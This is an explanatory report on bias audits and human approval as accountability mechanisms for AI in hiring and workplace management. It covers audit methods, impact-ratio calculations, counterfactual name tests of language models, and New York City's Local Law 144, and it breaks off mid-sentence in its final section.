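# Audits and human approval as accountability tools for workplace AI decisions

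## What are audits and human approval, and what is accountability?

Employers use software to help decide whom to hire, promote, discipline or dismiss, and to help set schedules and pay. Pre-deployment audits and human approval are meant to keep these decisions accountable. A decision is accountable, roughly, when whoever made it has to explain it to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. A pre-deployment audit systematically tests a system against stated criteria before an employer uses it on real applicants or workers. Human approval requires a person to accept the system's output before it takes effect, and is one form of what engineers and lawyers call a "human in the loop".

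An automated decision system ("the system") is software whose score, ranking, classification or recommendation replaces or assists a human decision about a person. Some systems apply fixed rules, while others use machine learning, including large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. The vendor is the company that builds or sells the system, and the employer is the organisation that uses it.

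### The decisions at stake

Employers can use software in hiring before anyone has applied. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) lists commercial tools that write job descriptions, find candidates, read CVs, predict personality and analyse the words, faces and voices in video interviews. After hiring, other tools predict who will stay.

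Using software to do all or part of the job of managing people already in work is usually called algorithmic management. The OECD brief *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* divides it into 15 uses. Some instruct workers, for instance by allocating shifts and tasks. Others monitor workers' speed, location or tone on the telephone. The rest evaluate workers by setting targets, keeping a leaderboard, rewarding good performance or sanctioning poor performance.

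A dismissal matters more than one week's rota, but the smaller decisions add up. Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) analysed survey data from all 27 EU member states and found that algorithmic management is associated with less autonomy, fewer chances to take a break and more stress. The association was strongest where software directs how and how fast people work, but it does not establish that the software is the cause.

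### One application, from data to outcome

Suppose 400 people apply to a bank for one job and the bank has time to interview 20. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, their paper, divides the path each application would take into five stages.

1. Parsing. The software extracts structured facts (past jobs, skills, qualifications) from the CV and from the job description. CVs differ in layout and phrasing, so errors can begin here.
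2. Representation. The software turns each text into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. Older methods weight and count shared keywords, which is fairly easy to inspect but misses meaning. Newer methods give similar numbers to texts with similar meanings, and an outsider will find it harder to say why two texts match.
3. Scoring. The software compares the two vectors. A common measure is cosine similarity: multiply the vectors together entry by entry, add up the results, and divide by the product of the vectors' lengths. The score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Some systems skip this step and ask a language model for a recommendation.
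4. Shortlisting. The software ranks the applicants by score, and the top of the ranking goes to a recruiter.
5. Final decision. A human resources professional decides.

The vendor and the employer make choices that shape an applicant's score before anyone applies. *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process* (2025) presents a system that ranks people by combining technical fit, "culture fit" and penalties for risk, in proportions that the user can configure. Changing these proportions can move the same applicant up or down the ranking. Such systems attract employers because they can save time. In a test with 64 applicants for a single programming job, the system needed 1.70 hours per qualified candidate, while an experienced recruiter needed 3.33.

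The cut-off may have nothing to do with merit. *Better Together* (2025) describes a real hiring process in which recruiters had no fixed scoring rule and the length of the shortlist depended on how many interview slots were free. At the imagined bank, if the recruiter follows the ranking, the applicant in 21st place is rejected even if her score is almost the same as that of the applicant in 20th. The claim that "a human makes the final decision" may therefore be true only of the 20 people on the shortlist, since nobody may have opened the other 380 files.

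In their review of recruitment AI, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, Zhao and Wei (2026) separate systems that only recommend from those that automate an intermediate step and those that automate the final decision. None of the 40 works they coded establishes that software can safely make the final decision alone. However, the 40 works are a selection and do not measure what employers actually do.

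### How common such systems are

The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries and reported the results in the working paper *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). In the United States, 90% of managers said that their firm had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The average for France, Germany, Italy and Spain was 79%, and the figure for Japan was 40%. Tools that evaluate workers, which come closest to decisions about pay and discipline, were rarer outside the United States, with 35% of firms in the four European countries and 11% in Japan having them. Across all six countries, 14% of firms had tools to sanction poor performance and 23% had tools to reward good performance.

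A survey of workers gives more modest figures. In *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe*, Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues (2025) report telephone interviews with 70,316 people across the EU. Interviewers asked whether automatic systems with little or no human input sometimes did what a manager would typically do. Such a system allocated shifts for 24% of EU workers and tasks for 21%, according to their answers. In addition, 12% said they were automatically ranked against colleagues, and 7% said they could automatically lose shifts if their rating fell too low.

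Much of the gap comes from definitions. The OECD counted a firm as an adopter if it had any one of the 15 tools, even just a digital record of working time, and many of these tools contain no AI. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues treat monitoring separately. The two surveys also count different units, firms and workers, and a firm may own a tool that affects only a few of its staff. The workers' answers are the better guide to how many people are subject to automated decisions.

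Figures for 2026 come mainly from the United States. House (2026), in *The State of AI in HR in 2026*, summarises a survey by SHRM, an association of human resources professionals. The survey found that 39% of organisations had introduced AI in human resources, most often in recruiting (27%), and that 56% of human resources departments did not formally measure whether their AI worked. Surveys of individual hiring managers found much higher use, at nearly 80% in CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* and 73% in WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026).

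Two surveys differ widely on how often AI decides on applicants with little or no human review, the figure that matters most for human approval. In a survey reported by CPA Practice Advisor, 6% of hiring managers said that AI could advance or reject candidates with limited human review. In one reported by WICPA, 65% said that AI automatically rejected applicants before a human had reviewed them. Different wording may explain part of the gap, but a tenfold difference is too large to treat either number as the rate of automatic rejection. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025) concluded that most algorithmic management in Europe assists managers and does not fully automate their decisions.

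### Accountability as a relation

When the OECD asked managers whose firms use the tools about problems they had observed, 28% cited unclear accountability for a wrong decision, the most common answer. Difficulty in following the software's logic and poor protection of workers' health were each cited by 27%.

People often use "accountability" as general praise for good conduct. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue, which is a quality people admire in an official, from accountability as a mechanism, which is an arrangement through which someone can call the official to account. Only the mechanism is a matter of fact that an outsider can check.

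Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines the mechanism of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. If the applicant in 21st place took the bank to an employment tribunal, the bank would be the actor and the tribunal would be the forum. The bank would have to explain what its system measured and why it relied on the result. The tribunal could ask further questions, rule against the bank and order it to pay. If the bank only published a description of the system on its website, that would be transparency. Bovens regards transparency as an important precondition of accountability but not a substitute for it, because no particular forum has to examine what the bank has disclosed.

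Scholars have disagreed about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences, since some hold that reporting, debate and judgement are enough. Bovens includes them because the possibility of a sanction, even if none is imposed, distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman without power to punish may still secure redress, and because a forum may judge an actor favourably and reward it. Kun (2025) applies the same scheme to AI in *Can AI be Accountable?* and says more bluntly that there is no accountability without a sanction.

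For AI decisions at work, the actor is the employer, the vendor or a member of their staff. Kun sometimes treats the AI itself as the actor, but that would be a mistake here because software cannot have obligations or be penalized. In his own mechanism, the forum questions a responsible party about the AI.

### Who the forum is at work

Bovens wrote about public bodies, which answer to parliaments and voters as well as to courts. A private employer answers to different forums, some of which have more power than others.

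Applicants and workers have the most at stake and the least leverage. They can ask for an explanation if they know software was involved, but individually they can rarely impose anything on the employer. They may do better acting together. Almost two-thirds of firms in the OECD survey said they consulted workers or their representatives. TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, a trade union response, objects that these consultations mainly reach managers.

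Courts and regulators can impose formal consequences. Bovens calls legal accountability the least ambiguous kind, because courts judge by detailed standards. But a court must wait for somebody to bring a case, and a duty has little effect on an employer who is unaware of it. According to House, 57% of human resources professionals in US states with rules on AI in employment did not know of those rules, and of those who knew, only 12% had taken steps to comply.

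The public, through journalists and campaign groups, can damage a company's reputation. Bovens doubts that such groups are always full forums, since they often lack the means to judge and sanction. Management is also a forum, because a recruiter answers to a superior who can question and discipline her. Nearly 90% of managers in the OECD survey said their firm had at least one internal safeguard, such as guidelines, regular audits or a complaints channel. But an internal forum shares the employer's interests, and an applicant has no standing before it.

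When there are several forums, each applies its own criteria, which Bovens calls the problem of "many eyes". A regulator may want to know how women fared compared with men, senior management may want to know what the system costs, and the applicant may want to know why she was turned down. The reverse is the problem of "many hands", where a forum may struggle to establish who contributed what to a decision. At the imagined bank, one company may have built the language model, another may have built the recruitment software, and a recruiter may have accepted the list. Punzi and colleagues point out that the software maker may lack the technical information about the underlying model needed to show legal compliance, which leaves the employer in a weak position to oversee the system.

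### Where the two tools fit

An audit takes place before use and covers many cases. A bias audit only compares results across groups, such as those defined by sex or race. The auditor might calculate the impact ratio, which compares the rates at which a system selects different groups. The aim is to detect signs of disparate impact, where a practice that looks neutral disadvantages a protected group and is not justified by the needs of the job. No single file could reveal such a pattern. However, an audit is of little help to an individual applicant whose CV the software has misread.

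Approval happens when a decision is made and covers one case. A reviewer reading the file may notice that the software has missed a qualification, and she can then override its output. But it is hard for her to see from one case that the system marks down every member of a group by a few points.

Supporters expect audits first of all to prevent harm, because the vendor can repair a fault before anyone loses a job over it. An audit should also leave a record that a regulator or court could later use to ask what the employer knew when it began using the system. Kun explains that a forum usually depends on the actor's cooperation for detailed information, and an audit is one way to learn what the system does.

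Supporters of human approval expect it to provide a reason for each decision and a person responsible for it. Acas, the public body that advises British employers and workers on employment relations, recommends that algorithms advise managers without replacing them and that a human manager always have final responsibility. On this view, a manager who has to sign a dismissal will look for grounds she can defend, and the worker will know whose decision to challenge.

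Neither tool amounts to accountability on its own. In Bovens's terms, both are forms of control, which includes any means of directing conduct, beforehand or afterwards. Control becomes accountability only where an actor has to explain itself to a forum. An audit report that stays in the vendor's files does not meet that condition, and neither does an approval that nobody can ask the manager to justify. Having to explain a decision can also influence it beforehand. Bovens notes that some parliaments require ministers to defend their position before they travel to a European meeting, and that actors who expect criticism often adjust their conduct early. An employer who has to show an audit to a regulator before using a system is in a similar position.

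Approval also depends on what the reviewer does. Meaningful human review is review by someone with the information, time, competence and authority to reach a different decision. Under data protection law, a decision without any such review is solely automated. Rubber-stamping means approving outputs without examining them. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Automation bias can lead to rubber-stamping, but so can a lack of time, such as having one afternoon to review 400 files. It can also affect a reviewer who reads every page carefully but still defers to the system's score.

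## How does an audit test a system before it is used?

In 2020 journalists and academics did most public audits of algorithms, and they could usually test a system only after it had begun to affect people. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) described a procedure for testing a system earlier, while its developers can still change or abandon it. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google, and they borrowed heavily from aerospace, medical devices and finance, where audits are routine. The procedure's five stages are scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Auditors of hiring software still have to take much the same steps, although later researchers have proposed stricter rules for several of them.

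### From scope to decision

In the scoping stage, the product team gives auditors its requirements and ethical principles, and the auditors establish what standards the system must meet. They then review its intended use and assess its social impact, including whom it might harm. Ideally, outside experts and people in the groups most at risk help with this review, because developers may not notice their own assumptions.

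Auditors of hiring software must also decide what "the system" includes. The imagined bank might combine a CV parser from one company, a matching model from another and its own cut-off. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* points out that each part can pass a test on its own while the combination discriminates. Suppose the parser misses foreign qualifications slightly more often than domestic ones, which lowers the scores of people who hold them by a point or two. This reduces their chances of an interview a little if the bank interviews half of its applicants, but can reduce them by a much larger proportion if it interviews one in 20.

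In the next stage, mapping, auditors find out who built and controls each part of the system, read the records of earlier versions and interview the engineers. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering that lists the ways a design could fail and the consequences of each failure. For the bank's software, the list might include a parser that scrambles two-column CVs, or a model that treats a career break as missing experience.

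During artifact collection, auditors gather the documents they need for testing. These include two standard documents, datasheets and model cards. A datasheet records where a dataset came from and how its makers collected it, and a model card records what a model is for and how well it performs for different groups. Auditors may require the product team to write any missing documents.

What auditors can find depends on what they have access to. To compare selection rates, they need only a list of outcomes and each applicant's group. To test the effect of a changed name, they need permission to submit invented applications. To find out why a gap exists, they usually need the training data and the model's internal workings, which companies often protect as trade secrets. Raji and colleagues favour internal auditors partly because they can get this access, but concede that a company's own staff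 share its interests.

Testing starts with the risks the auditors ranked highest. In adversarial testing, they try to make the system fail by giving it difficult inputs, such as the CV with two columns. They then rate each risk as high, medium or low, based on how likely the failure is and how much damage it would do.

In the reflection stage, the auditors compare the results with the standards they began with and agree on a repair plan with the engineers. The plan might include retraining the model on more varied data, redesigning another part of the product or forbidding certain uses. Management then decides whether to launch, delay or abandon the system. Raji and colleagues use two invented products to illustrate how an audit could lead to such a decision. The company could go ahead with a smile-detecting photo booth after some retraining and redesign, but it might have to cancel a tool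 that screens reports of child abuse. Because both cases are hypothetical, they don't show how often audits lead to these decisions.

Engineers who find unequal results will also want to know how much inequality is acceptable, but Raji and colleagues leave that threshold for others to set. Later proposals are more specific about evidence. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), auditors check a system against a fixed list of criteria. They must establish, for example, where any test data came from, how applicants' race and sex were determined, and whether the latest analysis is still appropriate.

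*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) lists nine items that auditors should disclose, including what they compared and which groups they left out. Auditors should also repeat the analysis with different random seeds, the starting numbers for a program's random choices. Otherwise, readers may mistake random variation for an effect of the missing data. None of the items requires an institution to collect new demographic data.

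### Choosing the data

Before an employer first uses a system, the system has not processed any of that employer's applications, so the auditor needs other data. The auditor can use other employers' records, run the employer's past applications through the new system, or create fictional applications.

New York City requires an annual bias audit of many hiring tools and regulates which data the audit may use. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023) distinguishes "historical data", which comes from real use of the tool, from "test data", which is any other data. An employer that is new to a tool may rely on test data, or on historical data that comes entirely from other employers. An employer that has used the tool for years may rely on test data only if there is too little historical data for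 a statistically significant audit.

### Selection rates and impact ratios

A bias audit usually starts with the selection rate:

selection rate = people in the group whom the system selects ÷ people in the group who applied

If 100 Hispanic women apply and 40 get an interview, their selection rate is 40%. The impact ratio compares each group with the group that did best:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

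Some systems score applicants without selecting anyone. For these, New York's rules use a scoring rate, based on the median score of everyone in the sample:

scoring rate = people in the group who score above the median ÷ people in the group whom the system scored

The impact ratio is a group's scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group. Auditors must calculate these figures by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Black women.

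Whether a system seems fair can depend on which measure the audit uses. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job and the system scores them all. Of the 500 people who score above the median, 260 are men and 240 are women. But the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, of whom 62 are men and 38 are women.

| Measure | Men | Women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring above the median | 260/500 = 0.52 | 240/500 = 0.48 | 0.48/0.52 = 0.92 |
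| Being in the top 100 | 62/500 = 0.124 | 38/500 = 0.076 | 0.076/0.124 = 0.61 |

An auditor who uses the median as the cut-off will report a ratio of 0.92, which is above four-fifths, while one who uses the employer's real cut-off will report 0.61, which is below it. Both calculations are correct for the same scores, because men and women are almost equally common in the upper half but men are concentrated near the top of it. Chance is unlikely to explain the 62 to 38 split, because a random draw of 100 people from these applicants would be at least that uneven less than 2% of the time.

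Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, found the same weakness in theoretical examples and in data from a real recruitment process. They found that comparing the groups' average scores, as an earlier draft of New York's rules did, could also underestimate bias. Neither measure covers the whole range of scores.

An auditor can avoid the problem by calculating the ratio at the cut-off that the employer will use. However, some employers do not know the cut-off in advance, like the recruiters whose shortlist depended on how many interview slots were free. For these employers, the auditor can calculate and report the ratio at several plausible cut-offs, such as the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%.

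### The four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule comes from 1978 guidelines by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US law against job discrimination, and other federal agencies. If a group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate, that is a sign of disparate impact, and the employer should be ready to show that its selection method is job-related. The rule is easy to apply, but it doesn't account for sample size.

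Suppose 20 men and 20 women apply, and the system selects 10 men and 7 women. The impact ratio is 0.70, so the system fails. But if the employer had picked 17 applicants at random, the split would have been at least this uneven about half the time. The system would also have passed if it had selected one more woman, because the ratio would have been exactly 0.80.

The rule can be too lenient with large samples. If a system selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,500 of 10,000 women, the ratio of the selection rates is 0.90 and the system passes, even though chance alone would almost never lead it to select 500 fewer women than men.

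US courts often look at statistical significance, which measures how unlikely a gap would be by chance alone. The EEOC warned in 2023 that it might not consider the four-fifths rule enough to show that a system was lawful, according to Mondaq's *EEOC Takes On Title VII And AI*. An auditor does best to report the ratio of selection rates, the number of people in each group and the result of a significance test.

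The federal government has since retreated from disparate impact. In September 2025 the EEOC told its offices to close complaints based on it, according to a memo described in The Independent's *Civil rights agency drops a key tool used to investigate workplace discrimination*. On 16 October 2026 the EEOC sent the White House a final rule that would withdraw the interpretive parts of the 1978 guidelines. National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* says these will likely include the guidance on identifying disparate impact. Employers can still face disparate impact claims in court, because the liability comes from the Civil Rights Act of 1964, not the guidelines. New York's rules still require employers to publish impact ratios, although they set no pass mark.

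### Changing only the name

An impact ratio cannot show why two groups' results differ, since the applicants may differ in education or experience. In a counterfactual test, the auditor rules out those differences by submitting applications that are identical except for one signal of group membership, usually the name, and checking whether the result changes.

Economists first used this method on human recruiters. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) applied it to 14 language models. They created four pairs of candidates for each of 6,006 real US advertisements for entry-level jobs, or 24,024 pairs in total. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a typically Black name and the other a typically White name. Each model answered "yes" or "no" to whether each candidate should get a telephone interview.

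Only pairs with different answers affect the result. GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023, gave different answers for 1,396 pairs. The answers favoured the White name in 953 of them and the Black name in 443. Dividing the difference of 510 pairs by 24,024 gives a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. An earlier field experiment with human recruiters at 108 large US companies found a gap of 1.6 points.

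None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5-turbo was also the only model that significantly favoured men. Of the 12 later models that Gao and colleagues tested for sex bias, ten favoured women and two showed no clear gap. The table gives the results for five models. A positive number means the model favoured White or male names.

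| Model | Race gap (points) | Sex gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

Some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance, since testing many models will turn up a few false gaps. The race gap for Gemini-2.5-flash and the sex gap for Gemma-4-31B are no longer statistically significant after a correction for this.

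The effect of a two-point gap depends on how selective the employer is. If a system calls back 50% of White applicants, a gap of 2.12 points gives an impact ratio of 0.96. If it calls back only 10%, the same gap gives a ratio of 0.79, which fails the four-fifths rule.

Gao and colleagues tested the models on their own, using one fixed instruction and asking for a one-word answer. A vendor's product adds its own instructions, data and ranking method, so the results do not establish how any commercial tool would behave. But they do show that an auditor cannot assume which group a system will favour.

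An average can also hide erratic treatment. Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the largest gap in favour of Black names, gave different answers within 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total. That share is five times its average gap because most of the differences cancelled out.

In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) tested whether an applicant's name changes how language models summarise a CV for a later reader. They generated 982,656 summaries with four models, giving each CV eight names that suggested different combinations of race and sex. They also ran every version twice under the same name to separate the effect of the name from random variation. The facts in the summaries stayed largely stable, and the average differences in length and tone were negligible. The sentence that judged the applicant's fit for the job varied more, mainly in rare, extreme cases.

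Nghiem and colleagues then had a language model make hiring judgements from the summaries. The applicant's name made these judgements less consistent without steadily helping or harming any one group. A bias audit could miss this, even though an applicant might lose an interview because of her name. Auditors who run counterfactual tests should therefore report how often the answer changed as well as the average gap between groups.

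Two newer proposals aim to make such tests more practical. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) uses language models to write neutral CVs and then make copies that each add one demographic signal, so the auditor does not need to find real applications that match.

Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes testing every decision separately. The method scores an applicant, replaces the details that reveal a protected characteristic with those of the most favoured group, and scores the applicant again:

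shift = score of the real application − score of the altered application

A negative shift means the protected details lowered the score. If the change would move the applicant across the cut-off, the software flags the decision for review. In a test on census data, reviewers who followed this method would have found 55% of the harmed people by checking 5% of the decisions. If they had chosen decisions by group membership, they would have found 6%.

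The comparison favors the method, because Barach defines a harmed person as someone whose rejection this same change would reverse. The tests also used data on incomes and criminal risk, not job applications. The method could still help an employer that has failed a bias audit identify which decisions to review.

### What these tests leave out

A system can treat groups equally and still be useless for finding able applicants. If the imagined bank drew its 20 interviewees by lottery, changing a name would make no difference and no group would be at a disadvantage on average, but the selection would have nothing to do with ability. Conversely, a low impact ratio does not prove that a system has made mistakes. Suppose 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants hold a licence that the job legally requires. A system that selects exactly the licence holders has an impact ratio of 0.70,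 even though it makes no errors.

To learn whether scores predict performance, an employer has to compare them with how people later do in the job. Before it starts using the system, it can at best rely on such evidence from elsewhere. Even after it starts, it never sees how the people it rejected would have performed.

An auditor might define fairness as equal selection rates, equal error rates or equally accurate predictions in every group. A system generally cannot satisfy all three when the groups differ, so one that passes under one definition may fail under another. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* warns that the makers of different components may each choose a different definition, leaving the combined system without a consistent standard.

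Audits often leave out older and disabled applicants. New York's rules require results only for sex, race and ethnicity, so an audit can meet them without any information about age or disability. Changing the name on an application does little to test for bias against these groups, because a name reveals no disability and is a poor guide to age. An auditor could instead change a graduation date or add a long absence from work, but disabilities vary so much that a test of one may reveal little about another. Deleting every mention of a disability is not a reliable remedy, since software can sometimes infer it from other details.

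Missing data can turn a failing result into a passing one. In the earlier example, the employer interviewed 62 of 500 men and 38 of 500 women. If 150 of the rejected women had not stated their sex, the auditor would count only 350 women, and their selection rate would rise from 0.076 to 0.109. The impact ratio would rise from 0.61 to 0.88, even though the system's decisions had not changed.

New York's rules require auditors to report the number of applicants whose race or sex is unknown. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that auditors may not guess an applicant's race or sex from other information. This ban prevents errors from wrong guesses, but it also leaves applicants in the unknown category out of the comparison. Auditors may also omit the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids unreliable ratios, but *What we learned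 while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) objects that the omitted groups are often the most vulnerable to bias.

In the United States, such data may become scarcer. On 9 November 2026 the EEOC sent the White House a final rule to abolish the EEO-1, an annual report in which larger employers count their staff by job, race and sex, according to Duane Morris' *EEOC Moves To Finalize Elimination Of EEO-1 Reporting* (2026). New York's audit rules take their categories from that form. The EEOC also plans to stop requiring employers to keep the data they need to compare selection by race, sex and ethnicity, though this proposal is at an earlier stage, according to National Law Review.

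Results based on other employers' data may not carry over, because an impact ratio describes one system with one set of applicants and one cut-off. A supermarket's records may be a poor guide to how the same software would rank applicants to a bank, and records from another city may cover a very different population. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* reports that the population figures in some New York audits suggested that the data came from outside the city. An employer's own data can also become unrepresentative if a hiring surge or layoffs elsewhere change who applies. Most tests also cover only the software, while the outcome for an applicant may depend on how a recruiter responds to the score.

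A vendor may change the system after the audit. The OpenAI models that Gao and colleagues tested favoured White names by 2.12 points in 2023 and Black names by 0.61 points in 2024, and showed no clear gap in 2026. A vendor that replaced one of these models with the next could reverse the direction of the bias while the employer still relied on the old audit. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* recommends a new audit after every vendor update and at least once a quarter. It also recommends recording the system version and settings used for each decision. Without that record, an employer may not be able to tell whether the auditor tested the version that rejected an applicant.

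## What happened when New York City made audits compulsory?

In July 2023 New York City began enforcing a law that requires employers to commission bias audits of their hiring software and publish the results. It was the first law in the world to do this for commercial systems, according to Wright and colleagues in *Null Compliance* (2024). The City Council passed the law, known as Local Law 144, in November 2021. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection ("the department"), which enforces it, published two drafts of its detailed rules before finalizing them in April 2023.

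### What employers must do

City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) and its rules allow an employer to use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for a job or a promotion only if an independent auditor has audited the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish on its website the date it began using the tool and a summary of the audit results, including the selection rates and impact ratios.

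Employers must tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that they will use such a tool and which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. They can do this with one general notice on the careers page of their website instead of contacting each candidate. Ten business days after posting it, they can use the tool for every later vacancy.

The notice must include instructions for requesting a different selection process. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes this as a right to "opt out", but the rules state that employers need not provide one. A disabled applicant may have a right to an accommodation under other laws, but anyone else who wants to avoid the software may have to apply elsewhere.

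The law covers only hiring and promotion, so an employer can use software to discipline, dismiss, pay or schedule its staff without an audit. It also leaves out software that searches a bank of CVs or invites people to apply, because the rules define a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific position. The job must be based at least part of the time at an office in the city, or be a remote job attached to one. The law also covers employment agencies located in the city.

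A first violation carries a fine of up to $500, and each later one between $500 and $1,500. Every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, as does each failure to give a required notice. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day for 365 days. They add that the law does not specify whether violations multiply with the number of tools, applicants or advertisements.

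An employer faces these penalties for having no audit, but not for a bad audit result. In one example from the rules, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit". Only 3 of 12 Asian women score above the median, compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men, which gives an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer that published this figure would comply with Local Law 144 and could keep using the tool. Other anti-discrimination laws would still apply, and the department refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

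### How a human decision can take a tool outside the law

The law applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Under the final rules, a tool meets that definition only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement. The first draft of the rules, in September 2022, also covered tools that "modify" such conclusions, but the department dropped that word in December 2022 after comments from employers, vendors, law firms and campaign groups.

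Both drafts of the rules covered only software whose makers had refined it by particular methods, such as testing it on separate data. The department widened the definition in the final rules by removing that condition. But this change does not help an applicant if the employer can show that the software's output carried too little weight in the decision.

The imagined bank, with 400 applicants and 20 interviews, could use the same software in any of four ways. Going by the wording of the rules, its duties would differ as follows.

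| How the bank chooses whom to interview | Does the law apply? |
|---|---|
| The software rejects the 380 lowest scorers and nobody opens their files | Yes, because the bank relies solely on the score |
| The score counts for 40%, a recruiter's rating for 30% and a written test for 30% | Yes, because the score has the most weight |
| The score and the recruiter's rating count for 50% each | Apparently not, because neither outweighs the other |
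| The recruiter ranks everyone, then adjusts her ranking after seeing the scores | Only if the scores overrule her conclusions |

An employer is not exempt just because a person makes the decision at the end of the process, as the first row shows. The rules require an audit even if the employer uses the tool only to screen people at an early stage. The exemption applies when a person has a formal role at the stage where the software is used, as in the third row.

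The recruiter's role may be nominal. If she sees the software's score first and rates nearly all applicants about the same, the score decides who gets an interview, even though it officially counts for only half. The rules set no standard for how carefully she must read the files or how often she must disagree with the score. An employer can therefore use human approval as a reason to skip the audit, and rubber-stamping may work as well for this as meaningful review.

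Wright and colleagues see some merit in the exemption because it may encourage employers to rely less on software. But under it, an applicant could be assessed by the same product at two companies and be protected by an audit at only one. They would prefer the law to cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result.

Even where the law applies, the audit may not cover what the recruiter does. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules don't specify whether the auditor must test the tool alone, the whole process around it or some part of that process.

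### How many employers published an audit

To test the law from a job seeker's position, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell students look for audit reports and notices from 391 employers in October and November 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles, and the researchers checked their findings. The researchers drew the employers at random from a list made up mainly of firms that hire Cornell graduates or offer many internships, so the results are most informative about professional jobs.

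| Employers | Number | With an audit report | With a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. Consumer Reports also emailed employers to ask about the law, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and two supplied audit reports that the students had missed.

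Wright and colleagues argue that nobody can calculate a compliance rate from figures such as this 5%. An employer without a published audit may not use a covered tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It may still be looking for an auditor, or it may have an audit and be keeping it private. Some of these employers are breaking the law and others are not, but an outsider cannot tell which, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

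The search may also have missed some documents, because the students did not submit applications and so could not see notices that employers send by email. They often found nothing even after clicking through an average of 17 pages for a notice and 19 for an audit report. Only 31% of the documents they flagged as possible audit reports were audit reports. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer saying that the law did not cover its tool. Others told applicants that they did not rely solely on such tools, but that alone does not exempt them from the law. If trained students with half an hour had this much trouble, few applicants are likely to use an audit to decide where to apply.

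### What the published audits contained

For a second study, *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for every audit that employers, vendors and auditors had published from July 2023 to early November 2024. They spent hundreds of hours and found 44 reports, which contained 116 audits because one report can cover several tools or jobs. None dealt only with promotion.

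They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to track job applications. The gap is wide, but the figures are not directly comparable because some of this software may only store and sort files.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios involved race, alone or combined with sex. Wright and colleagues found only nine ratios below 0.8 among 386 in an earlier and smaller set of 13 reports. Low ratios can be rare and still appear in many audits, because a single audit can contain more than 20 ratios. If nine in every 386 ratios were low and the low ones were scattered at random, about 38% of audits with 20 ratios each would contain at least one.

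The published ratios may also be wrong, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. A few lacked it for far more applicants than they had it for. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter by assuming that everyone whose details were missing belonged to the group in question. If x is the number of such people, then:

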